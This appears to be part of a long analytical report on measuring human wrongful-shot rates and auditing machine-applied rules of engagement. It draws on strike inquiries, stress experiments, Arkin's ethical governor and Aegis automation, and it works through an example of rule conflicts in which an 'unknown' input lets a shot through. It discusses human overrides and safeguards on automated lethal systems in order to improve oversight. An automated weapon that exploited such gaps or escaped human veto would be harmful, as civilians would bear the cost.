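On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul had much more time to decide whether to fire. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. They had surveillance drones follow a white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

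The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike that November. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The confirmation bias resembles the scenario fulfilment described in the Vincennes report, although these analysts were not under fire. Said also reported that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. The video therefore establishes that the evidence was available, but not whether anyone involved in the decision to fire noticed it.

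The USS Gettysburg case looks more like that of the Vincennes. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and fired at a second. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The ship had been defending against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team failed to correct him. It also criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of the carrier's group.

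The Navy concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision was wrong given all the available information, but Crowe had judged Rogers largely by the information that reached him, including the mistaken parts. By Crowe's standard, a captain whose crew misinforms him can make a correct decision to shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. The circumstances also differed, since the Gettysburg, unlike Rogers's ship, was not in a close-range gun battle. An auditor who combined the two verdicts in one error rate would mix two definitions of error. It would be better to score the crew and captain as one decision-maker, as a tester would score a machine and its sensors together, and to record separately where the mistake began.

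### Minab and the offices that track civilian harm

On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources disagree about how many people died. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (The Week, 2026) gives 175 or more. Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, which the US government had not confirmed as of March (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

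Hegseth announced then that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. News organisations had already reported a preliminary finding that the command had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Unnamed officials later gave Bloomberg a fuller account, and nearly everything publicly known about the inquiry's findings comes from them.

According to these officials, the error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 new walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore kept its military classification and went into Maven, the Palantir software that US commanders use to assemble and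 coordinate targets. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials described an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. This makes errors hard to count, because it is hard to identify a person who decided to fire in the way a soldier at a checkpoint does. The crew that launched the missiles may have followed its orders exactly. The officials' account includes haste but little fear or anger, and an automated rule set that used the same database would have repeated the mistake.

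The investigation of the Iran school strike began in March and was "all but complete" for months, but the Pentagon did not publish it. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to wait until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. Officially, the inquiry was still going on. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, a Russian regional site, 2026) reported that the causes were still not public.

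A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another one the same day were war crimes, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission judged that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its published 18-page report is not binding. The mission assessed compliance with the law of armed conflict, so an auditor of rules of engagement would also need the orders for the strike.

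The offices that might have caught the error, or at least recorded it properly, had shrunk before the war. After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm, and Congress created an office for it in 2022. Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams doing this work. The Los Angeles Times reports that he cut staff across several of them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and cut Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

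The US military has shown some signs of renewed interest in reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon added material on it to its targeting doctrine in April, as Bloomberg News reported, and Central Command held a symposium on the subject in October. Neither replaces the staff who would collect and check reports after each strike. With fewer people doing that work, the number of confirmed civilian deaths could fall even if actual deaths rose.

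### What an auditor can take from it

Error rates calculated from the Persian Gulf figures can easily mislead. Adding Flight 655 to the 150 challenges of the previous month gives one wrongful shot in 151, or about 0.7 per cent. Only two of those 150 challenges went to commercial aircraft, so the rate for airliners is one in three. If the auditor accepts the official view that Rogers decided correctly, the rate is zero. None of these is the error rate of US Navy captains, because nobody knows how many of the challenges were real decisions about whether to fire, and the shootdown itself determined when the period ends.

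More files would help only if the auditor also knew what they leave out. If a campaign's records contain k proven wrongful shots, a share d of all wrongful shots comes to light, and troops faced N encounters in which the rules forbade firing, then the wrongful-shot rate is k/(dN). If k is 20, d is plausibly between 20 and 80 per cent, and N is plausibly between 2,000 and 10,000, the rate lies between 0.25 and 5 per cent. A machine with a wrongful-shot rate of 1 per cent could therefore have four times the soldiers' rate or one fifth of it.

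The proven cases set a minimum for the number of wrongful shots, provided that the auditor checks them against the rules in force at the time. Wrongful holds have no comparable minimum, because they seldom lead to an inquiry unless the unit's own people die, as happened on the Stark. The auditor also cannot estimate correct holds from the shots, because the encounters in which people fired differ from those in which they held fire.

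Inquiries also cannot measure how stress affects decisions to fire. An inquiry can find that an exhausted crew made a mistake, but it does not count the equally exhausted crews that got the same decision right, and it cannot compare the encounter with the same one under calm conditions. Deliberate killings such as those in the Brereton report need to be counted separately. A machine might prevent some of them, but they provide little evidence of how well frightened soldiers apply rules they are trying to follow.

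The files are more useful for designing tests. They contain encounters that trained people misjudged, with realistic time limits. Rogers, for example, had less than a minute once the aircraft came within about ten miles. The Vincennes tapes preserve much of what the sensors detected, so a tester could replay the aircraft's approach for a new crew or a machine. The older cases also suggest faults to build into a test, such as a stray identification code, a confident but wrong report from a colleague, or a database entry nine years out of date. To calculate a rate from the results, the tester must know how many encounters each person faced and what the rules required in each, which is possible in an exercise or a laboratory but almost never in a war.

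## How stress changes human decisions to fire

Much of Arkin's evidence that people break the rules under stress comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, but hardly any of its questions were about firing a weapon. The evidence on decisions to fire comes mostly from experiments, many of which tested police officers rather than soldiers.

### The 2006 survey in Iraq

In August 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team of the Iraq war began examining the mental health of troops in Iraq. At the request of commanders there, it also studied battlefield ethics, which no earlier team had done. By October it had questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Army's own summary, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results describe heavily exposed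 troops rather than the whole force.

About 10 per cent of these soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which the team defined as damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives more detailed figures, along with those from a 2007 repeat of the survey.

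| Reported at least once | 2006 (1,320 people) | 2007 (2,195 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of the unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Members of the unit "ignore" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

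The published figures for 2006 are not quite consistent. Thirteen per cent of the soldiers reportedly damaged property, so the overall figure for mistreatment could be about 10 per cent only if hardly any Marines reported either kind. Warner and colleagues also say that 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while the list that Arkin takes from the official report implies 55 per cent. An auditor should check the original data before relying on either number.

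The attitudes drew more attention than the behaviour. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed among the main results that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and that more than 40 per cent of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that the Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, asked people to view the answers on torture in the context of the war, because these troops had been seeing their friends injured.

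The link with anger and combat matters most for Arkin's argument. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who screened positive for a mental-health problem, compared with those who screened negative. A later analysis, *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013), also linked aggression and specific combat experiences to unethical conduct.

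Warner and colleagues tried to separate these influences in a survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade. Post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted mistreatment once they adjusted for combat exposure. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7 per cent, so ten points would roughly double them. Only 28 soldiers in this analysis admitted to mistreatment, which is very few for a model with so many variables. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19 points for combat exposure, against 8 for the others, and they also met more civilians. They may have mistreated more people partly because they had more opportunities.

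### What the answers cannot show about firing

Arkin lists twelve findings from the survey. One mentions the rules of engagement, and none reports a decision to fire. Kicking a civilian in anger is a different failure from mistaking a shovel for a rifle, and a soldier's opinions about torture may not predict whether he will hold fire correctly at a checkpoint.

Even the questions about rules of engagement are hard to turn into error rates. Soldiers answered for their whole unit, so ten of them could be describing the same incident. The word "modify" could cover a commander's lawful decision to tighten the rules. The survey also didn't ask how many encounters each soldier had faced, so it cannot show how often soldiers misapplied the rules.

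The answers also depend on each soldier's honesty and idea of what was "necessary". Warner and colleagues say this somewhat subjective wording was meant to encourage honest reporting, which seems sensible, but two soldiers who did the same thing could answer differently. The survey also compares soldiers who saw heavy combat with others who saw little. Measuring a stress effect, the change in error rate between calm and combat conditions, requires observing the same people in both conditions or randomly assigning people to each.

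Among those who had received ethics training, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. This suggests a cause other than stress, since clearer rules or better instruction might have helped them whatever their state of mind.

### Poorer discrimination and greater readiness to shoot

Stress can increase wrongful shots by making a soldier worse at telling threats from harmless people, or more willing to fire on the same evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

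In the theory, each encounter leaves the soldier with an impression of how threatening the person is, and he fires when this impression exceeds some threshold. Real threats usually give a stronger impression than harmless people do, but the two ranges overlap. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the average impressions from threats and from harmless people. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the soldier is more ready to fire.

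Both can be calculated from two rates. Hits are the share of encounters requiring a shot in which the soldier fires, so a hit rate of 90 per cent means a wrongful-hold rate of 10 per cent. False alarms are the share of encounters requiring a hold in which he fires, which is the wrongful-shot rate. Then

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28.

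Suppose that a calm soldier has 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms. Stress could double his false alarms in either of these ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stressed, readier to shoot | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Stressed, poorer discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

When the soldier is only more willing to shoot, he can still tell threats from harmless people almost as well as before. If training or a stricter order moved his threshold back to the middle, his false alarm rate would fall to about 11 per cent, and he would still fire in 89 per cent of the encounters that required it. If he has become worse at telling threats from harmless people, a stricter threshold would reduce wrongful shots only by making him hold fire more often when he should shoot, so he needs rest, a better view or better information.

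Engineers set a machine's threshold for firing, and fear doesn't change it, so the machine has an advantage over people whose threshold shifts under stress. Whether it is also better at telling threats from non-threats depends on its sensors and software.

A lower threshold for firing isn't always a failure of self-control, however. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, on the training of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it, aim and fire, while officers already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for certainty may therefore be too late, and the rules may allow him to fire earlier. Even Arkin's robot would endanger other people by waiting if it were protecting them.

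The formulas assume that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which happens easily if each person faces only a few encounters.

### Police officers who could be shot back at

In the most relevant experiment, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012, *Shoot or don't shoot?*) tested 36 police officers with life-size video of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. Each officer took the test under low and high anxiety. A "shoot-back cannon" could fire small plastic bullets at the officer in the high-anxiety condition and was switched off in the low-anxiety one.

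*The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter article about the experiment, gives these figures. The officers averaged nearly 15 years' service and faced 48 trials in each condition, with the order of the conditions balanced. The cannon hit each officer's legs between five and seven times. Their own reports and their heart rates showed that it made them more anxious. With the cannon on, they shot about 18 per cent of surrendering suspects, up from about 12 per cent. They also fired at armed suspects slightly faster, in 467 milliseconds rather than 493.

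Taken at face value, stress raised the rate of wrongful shots by six percentage points, but each officer made few such errors. If half of the trials showed surrendering suspects, each officer wrongly shot about three of 24 such suspects when calm and a little over four when anxious.

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxiety made the officers more ready to shoot. Twenty officers wore eye trackers, and anxiety barely changed where they looked. In both conditions, wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct shots at armed suspects, which suggests that the officers fired before they had registered whether the suspect had a gun. Many officers said that with the cannon on, they often fired as soon as they saw a suspect.

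That explanation is plausible, but the false alarms alone don't establish it. If the officers' hit rate had stayed the same, the rise from 12 to 18 per cent would mean that d' fell by about 0.26 and c by about 0.13, so the officers would have become both worse at telling armed suspects from unarmed ones and readier to fire. If only their readiness had changed, hits would also have risen, for example from 90 to 94 per cent. Officers who already shoot nearly every armed suspect have little room for such a rise. Firing before the evidence is clear can also reduce discrimination, because the officer decides on less visual information.

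*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* reports an experiment in which a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrical one that posed a greater threat. The greater threat made officers shoot earlier, but it did not make them respond earlier when they only had to say when they would shoot. Their judgements of distance were the same in both cases. A test that asks soldiers to say what they would do, or perhaps just to press a key, could therefore miss an effect that appears when they hold a weapon.

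Recent reviews cover many studies but add little certainty. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, found 15 eye-tracking studies of police decisions, eight of which examined stress. In one of those eight, shooting accuracy fell from about 85 to 80 per cent under pressure. Shooting accuracy measures whether the bullet hits its target, not whether the officer should have fired.

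### Exhaustion and memory

Combat stress involves more than fear of being hit. Lieberman and colleagues (2005) tested 31 soldiers from an elite US Army unit during a 53-hour combat exercise that combined sleep loss, heat, dehydration and too little food. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* summarises the results as declines of 20 per cent on a reaction-time test and 40 per cent on a memory task, along with worse mood. It also reports that vigilance fell by 37 per cent after 72 hours of Navy SEAL training.

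These are large declines in fit and motivated people. They suggest that exhaustion could make soldiers worse at telling targets from non-targets, since a tired sentry may miss a signal he would normally notice. But none of these tests required anyone to choose between firing and holding fire, so a 40 per cent decline on a memory task doesn't mean 40 per cent more wrongful shots. Slower reactions could also give a soldier more time to see that someone is surrendering.

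Because the exercise combined several kinds of stress, it cannot show which one caused the impairment. *Understanding stressors in combination*, a 2026 review, reports that during survival training total sleep loss affected thinking more than going without food did. Lack of energy can still impair the ability to stop an action, which matters for someone about to fire. A commander might be able to reduce both problems by changing shifts and meals, without automating anything.

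Morgan and colleagues (2004) examined memory under much more personal stress. They studied 509 members of the US military at survival school, where instructors hold trainees in a mock prison camp. Each trainee went through a high-stress interrogation with physical confrontation and a low-stress one without it. A day after their release, trainees tried to identify their interrogators. In live line-ups, about 30 per cent identified the interrogator from the high-stress session, compared with about 62 per cent for the low-stress session. Trainees had spent more than half an hour with each interrogator, so brief exposure does not explain the errors.

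Recognising a face a day later is very different from deciding whether to shoot, so the result is more relevant to an auditor who has to rely on what soldiers say afterwards. A frightened soldier may sincerely misdescribe a man or a movement, and an auditor who builds a reference answer from that account will carry the error into the test.

Researchers disagree about how stress affects memory. Marr and colleagues surveyed 73 memory experts for *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, and 95 per cent of the eyewitness specialists and 81 per cent of those who study basic memory processes agreed that very high stress makes eyewitness testimony less accurate. But *Correcting myths about stress and memory* points out that only 61 per cent of the experts thought this claim was reliable enough to present in court. Most of the basic-memory researchers (78 per cent) agreed that stress during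 an event improves memory of it, but only 32 per cent of the eyewitness specialists did. Stress may help people remember details connected with the threat if someone asks them soon afterwards, so a soldier might remember a weapon well but forget who stood behind it.

### How far training can move the baseline

The effects of stress on people are not fixed, so a machine that outperforms poorly trained soldiers may not outperform the same soldiers after a few weeks of practice. In the best-known experiment on this point, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) trained people on computer tasks that required them to withhold or cancel a response. These people then shot fewer civilians in a shooting simulation.

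*Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat*, a student thesis, identifies several weaknesses in that experiment. The training combined two tasks, so it is unclear which one helped. The researchers did not measure, before and after training, how quickly participants could stop a response, so better self-control may not be the explanation. Nothing in the simulation threatened the participants, so the experiment cannot show whether the training still helps when people are afraid.

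A later randomised trial, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, had less encouraging results with inhibition training adapted to a military setting and delivered online. Participants improved on a task that required ignoring distracting symbols, but not on a shoot/don't-shoot task. An auditor should not assume that a few sessions of computer exercises will reduce wrongful shots.

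Practice under threat looks more promising, at least for marksmanship. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first the threat made all of them less accurate. After training, it no longer reduced the accuracy of the officers who had practised with anxiety. This shows that a stress effect may be smaller after a month's training, but not that the officers became better at choosing when to fire.

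Experience alone may not prevent wrongful shots under stress. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which longer service softened the effect of stress on shooting performance. In a realistic police scenario in *A Reasonable Officer*, however, 14 of about 122 officers wrongly shot a person who was holding a knife and threatening self-harm, and the odds of this error rose by 12 per cent with each year of service and 37 per cent with each level of training. Another 20 officers avoided that error but shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them. With only 14 cases, the finding about service and training is weak, but it is a good reason to check what people learn in training before describing them as well trained.

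Warner and colleagues came closest to testing training in war. In late 2007 a US general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his troops, about seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment. Officers and sergeants spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing the rules with their subordinates, using scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training and 421 soldiers from the same brigade about three months after it.

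| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Witnessed a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Members of the unit "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for violating the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% |

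The changes in hitting or kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement were small enough to be due to chance. Thirteen soldiers reported ignoring the rules before the training and 11 afterwards, so the survey was unlikely to detect a moderate improvement. The other changes in the table were statistically significant.

The study was not randomised and had no comparison group of soldiers who went without the training. Other things may have changed in the brigade over those months. Soldiers whose leaders had just lectured them about mistreatment may also have become less willing to admit to it. But the second group had seen somewhat more combat, and across Iraq longer deployments were associated with more misconduct. Time alone would therefore probably have made the figures worse.

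If even half of the improvement is real, a machine's lead over ordinary soldiers might shrink after those soldiers have a 90-minute discussion. A fair test should use people who know the current rules and have practised under pressure, and the auditor should report how much training they had. Testing ordinary soldiers as well makes sense if the machine would replace them, but that result measures the benefit over current practice, not over what people can do with training.

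The test must also be hard enough to reveal differences between people. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, two groups of cadets received different training and both scored near the maximum. Such a test can show that cadets handle clear cases well, but it reveals little about which group would make fewer mistakes in hard ones.

### From simulators to combat

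The case for applying the police experiments to soldiers is strongest at a checkpoint. A sentry, like a police officer, may have to judge within a second whether a stranger is reaching for a weapon, and is at risk if he waits. It is reasonable to expect fear to make him fire sooner too. The case is much weaker for a ship's captain or a drone crew. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide and relied on what other people told him. Soldiers may also have orders to fire on members of a hostile force, so a wrongful hold can occur even when the target is not threatening them.

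The threat in a laboratory is also mild. A plastic bullet to the leg hurts, but nobody expects to die from it. In the 2026 review of eye-tracking studies, officers who faced an armed attacker had heart rates of about 181 beats per minute, up from about 86. The effects in combat might therefore be larger than six percentage points, or of a different kind. The officers Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested also had less anxious personalities than the general population, so more anxious people might react more strongly.

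Simulators can also exaggerate errors. Participants expect a suspect to appear every few seconds, and many of those suspects are armed, while most drivers at most checkpoints are harmless. People who learn to expect a gun tend to fire on weaker evidence. To measure an error rate that applies in the field, testers need to include long stretches in which nothing happens, even though these make the exercise slower and more expensive.

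Small samples make the size of any effect uncertain. *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010) tested seven people. Even a sample of 36 is too small to say much about rare mistakes or differences between individuals. The same small group of researchers also ran several of the best-known experiments. Direct measurements in real combat are unlikely to provide the missing evidence, because security restrictions and ethical review boards hinder such research.

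In real confrontations, people can also wait too long to shoot. The article on police cadets cites research in which Norwegian officers tended to hold fire until a life-threatening situation had become an actual attack, which put them in avoidable danger. Their training, their rules or a reluctance to kill may have outweighed the tendency to shoot seen in the laboratory. A force that used the 18 per cent figure from the Dutch experiment as its human baseline could therefore overestimate how often its soldiers wrongly shoot and overlook cases where they wrongly hold fire.

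## Writing rules of engagement so that a machine can apply them and an auditor can check them

Comparing people with a machine is fair only if both work from the same rules. Soldiers receive the rules as sentences and a briefing, but software needs conditions it can evaluate. Someone has to translate the sentences into conditions, and a careless translation can change what the rules require.

### What survives translation

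Rules about area, time and authority are the easiest to turn into code. A machine can apply an order not to fire north of a river before 06:00 without a colonel's approval using only a position, a clock and a record of approvals. But the programmer still has to decide whether the rule refers to the position of the target, the launcher or everything within the blast radius, and how to handle the case where the colonel gave approval by radio and nobody entered it in the system.

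Other rules lose more in translation:

| Rule | What software might test | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only in the authorised area and period, with approval | Coordinates, clock, approval record | Little, if the inputs are correct |
| Positively identify the target | Whether a confidence score exceeds a threshold | How common real targets are in that place |
| Fire on hostile intent | Speed, direction, distance, response to warnings | Innocent reasons for the same behaviour, and threats that look different |
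| Avoid excessive civilian harm | A ceiling on expected deaths for each class of target | How much this target matters now, and harm other than death |
| Act reasonably | Whether the operator completed required steps | Judgement in situations that nobody foresaw |

The US rules define positive identification as reasonable certainty, which a programmer might turn into a threshold on a confidence score. Suppose that at one threshold the software flags 90 per cent of hostile cars and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If ten cars in 1,000 are hostile, it flags nine of them and about 20 harmless cars, so fewer than a third of the flagged cars are hostile. If half the cars are hostile, about 98 per cent of the flagged cars are, so whether the threshold gives reasonable certainty depends on how common hostile cars are where the software is used.

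Hostile intent is harder to write into a rule because software can measure only behaviour. A checkpoint rule might allow fire at any car that comes within 50 metres at more than 40 km/h after a warning. A frightened family could meet that condition, and an attacker who has learned the speed limit could avoid it by driving at 35 km/h. Lowering the limit would allow fire at more attackers but also at more families.

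A numerical ceiling on civilian deaths would make proportionality decisions easy to check, but it would hide disagreement about what is proportionate. The experts whom Statman and colleagues surveyed gave such different answers that any ceiling would conflict with many of them.

Governments that put civilian law into code have met the same division. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefits and taxes. The programming language Catala, which the French public finance administration has used for parts of its tax law, would suit rules of engagement well because it places each line of code beside the legal text it implements. With this layout, a military lawyer who cannot program could check whether a condition matches the order.

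### Arkin's ethical governor

The ethical governor, the checker that Arkin's team at Georgia Tech built in a simulator, shows what a translated rule set can look like. When the robot's control program proposes to fire, the governor works through five steps:

1. It collects evidence. Software turns sensor data, mission limits and outside intelligence into statements such as "target is within the kill zone". Each identification comes with a measure of certainty, which has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
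2. It checks the prohibitions. Each is a logical condition with a plain-language description, a note of its origin and a switch that makes it active or inactive. If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
3. It looks for an obligation, such as an order that enemy convoys must be engaged. If there is none, it blocks the shot.
4. It searches for an acceptable way to fire. It compares weapons and release positions, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the least expected harm.
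5. It permits the shot or vetoes it. After a veto it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can choose another plan.

The obligation step makes the governor hold fire unless the rules require a shot. This is stricter than the US standing rules, which often let a commander choose whether to fire. If an audit panel has labelled an encounter "either", the governor should therefore hold fire, unless someone has coded a permission as an obligation.

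The search step depends on a table that rates a target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and expected collateral damage from none to high. At level 1 the governor permits only shots with no collateral damage, while at level 5 it permits even high damage. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits. The values are hypothetical, but they show that whoever rates the target decides how much collateral damage is acceptable. Rating a target 5 rather than 4 permits high damage, and the software then applies that decision consistently.

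Arkin's team described two demonstrations with a simulated drone, whose control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an authorised kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, applied the prohibition on attacking such places, and blocked the attack.

In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack outright, and the order to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected bomb-release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments and found one that spared both. It permitted an attack from that position, even though the people in the taxi might die, because the target's rating allowed limited collateral damage.

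Both runs ended as the designers intended, but an auditor of the second would need to know whether the casualty estimate counted people indoors. The building checks used the area of structural damage. In the team's example figures for this bomb, structural damage reaches 500 feet and harm to civilians reaches 2,000 feet, so a building could pass the check while its residents were still in danger.

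Arkin (2009) reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* to the US Army Research Office, which funded the project, that the design, implementation and testing were complete. In the two demonstrations, testing meant showing that the logic ran correctly on scenes the designers had chosen. Neither measured an error rate or compared the governor with soldiers.

People can also overrule the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an operator could stop any shot or insist on one the robot had refused. To allow a refused shot, the system would explain its refusal, require approval from two people, and then notify military lawyers afterwards. This weakens the safety argument for a checker that can only veto, since two people can override the veto. An auditor should count overridden vetoes separately from the governor's own errors, and check which prohibitions were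 switched on.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the concept of Arkin's governor rather than its code. He argues that obeying the law of war and rules of engagement is not the same as acting ethically, and that the armed force the governor is supposed to restrain writes the rules of engagement itself. Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. An engine's owner has good reason to leave such a device alone, but a commander who is losing a battle may want looser limits.

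Arkin's design addresses part of this objection. It stores constraints from the law of war in a separate long-term memory and requires two-key permission to change them, while the rules for each mission are easier to change. How much protection this gives depends on who holds the keys. The objection matters less for an audit of obedience to orders, but it is a good reason not to certify any such machine as "ethical".

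### How Aegis captains approve rules in advance

The US Navy has relied for decades on pre-set engagement rules in Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes carried. Crews call these rules doctrine statements. Each statement sets how the system should respond to radar tracks that fall within the statement's limits.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes several levels of automation that a crew can assign to different kinds of threat. At most levels, a person must still act before a missile launches. At the highest, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that matches the statement unless someone intervenes. The captain approves the statements and controls when they take effect, and a hardware switch can block launches whatever the software recommends.

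The value of the captain's approval depends on how well the statement fits the local air traffic, because the same wording could be safe in mid-ocean and deadly beside a civilian air route. A statement limited to fast tracks below 3,000 feet would not have matched Iran Air Flight 655, which was far higher when the missiles hit. A statement that covered any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship might have matched it.

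The captain's signature alone is weak evidence that a statement suits the ship's current location. The auditor should find out what traffic the captain expected, which rules of engagement the statement was meant to apply, and whether anyone reviewed it after the ship moved or the orders changed.

### Checking every combination

Once the rules are conditions in software, an auditor can look for faults without waiting for an encounter that exposes them. Suppose that an automated rule set depends on six questions, each with the answer yes, no or unknown:

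- Is the target inside the authorised area?
- Is the time within the authorised period?
- Is the target positively identified as part of a declared hostile force?
- Has the right commander approved the engagement?
- Is the target attacking the unit or showing hostile intent?
- Is the target at a protected site, such as a hospital?

Three answers to each of six questions give 3⁶ = 729 cases, which a computer can list in an instant. The first draft of the rules has four lines, and the software obeys the first line that applies:

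1. If the target is attacking or showing hostile intent, shoot.
2. If the target is at a protected site, hold.
3. If area, time, identity and approval are all "yes", shoot.
4. Otherwise, hold.

Each line looks sensible. The drafter put self-defence first so that a unit under attack would not have to wait for approval or check a boundary on the map.

The auditor starts with conflicts, cases where one line calls for shooting and another for holding fire. There are 83, not counting conflicts with the final "otherwise" line. In 81 of them the target is attacking from a protected site, and the software shoots because the self-defence line comes first. The drafter meant to waive the paperwork but also cancelled the protection of hospitals, without stating this anywhere in the rules. In the other two conflicts the protected-site line comes first and the software holds fire.

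Gaps are cases that no specific line covers. There are 320, and they result in a hold only because of the final line. If a programmer left that line out, the result would depend on what the software does when no rule applies.

The auditor must also check how the rules treat "unknown". Weaker evidence should never turn a hold into a shot. To test this, the auditor changes each "yes" or "no" in every case to "unknown", one at a time, and compares the decisions before and after. There are 2,916 such comparisons, and the first draft fails two of them. In both, area, time, identity and approval are all confirmed, there is no confirmed attack, and the software holds fire because the target is recorded as being at a hospital. If a broken map link changes that record to "unknown", line 2 no longer applies and line 3 allows the shot.

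In a revised version, the machine shoots only if the answer on the protected site is a definite "no". If an attack is confirmed and the site is protected or its status is unknown, the machine asks a person and holds fire until it gets an answer.

| Situation | Cases | First draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack confirmed, protected site | 81 | Shoot | Ask a person |
| Attack confirmed, site unknown | 81 | Shoot | Ask a person |
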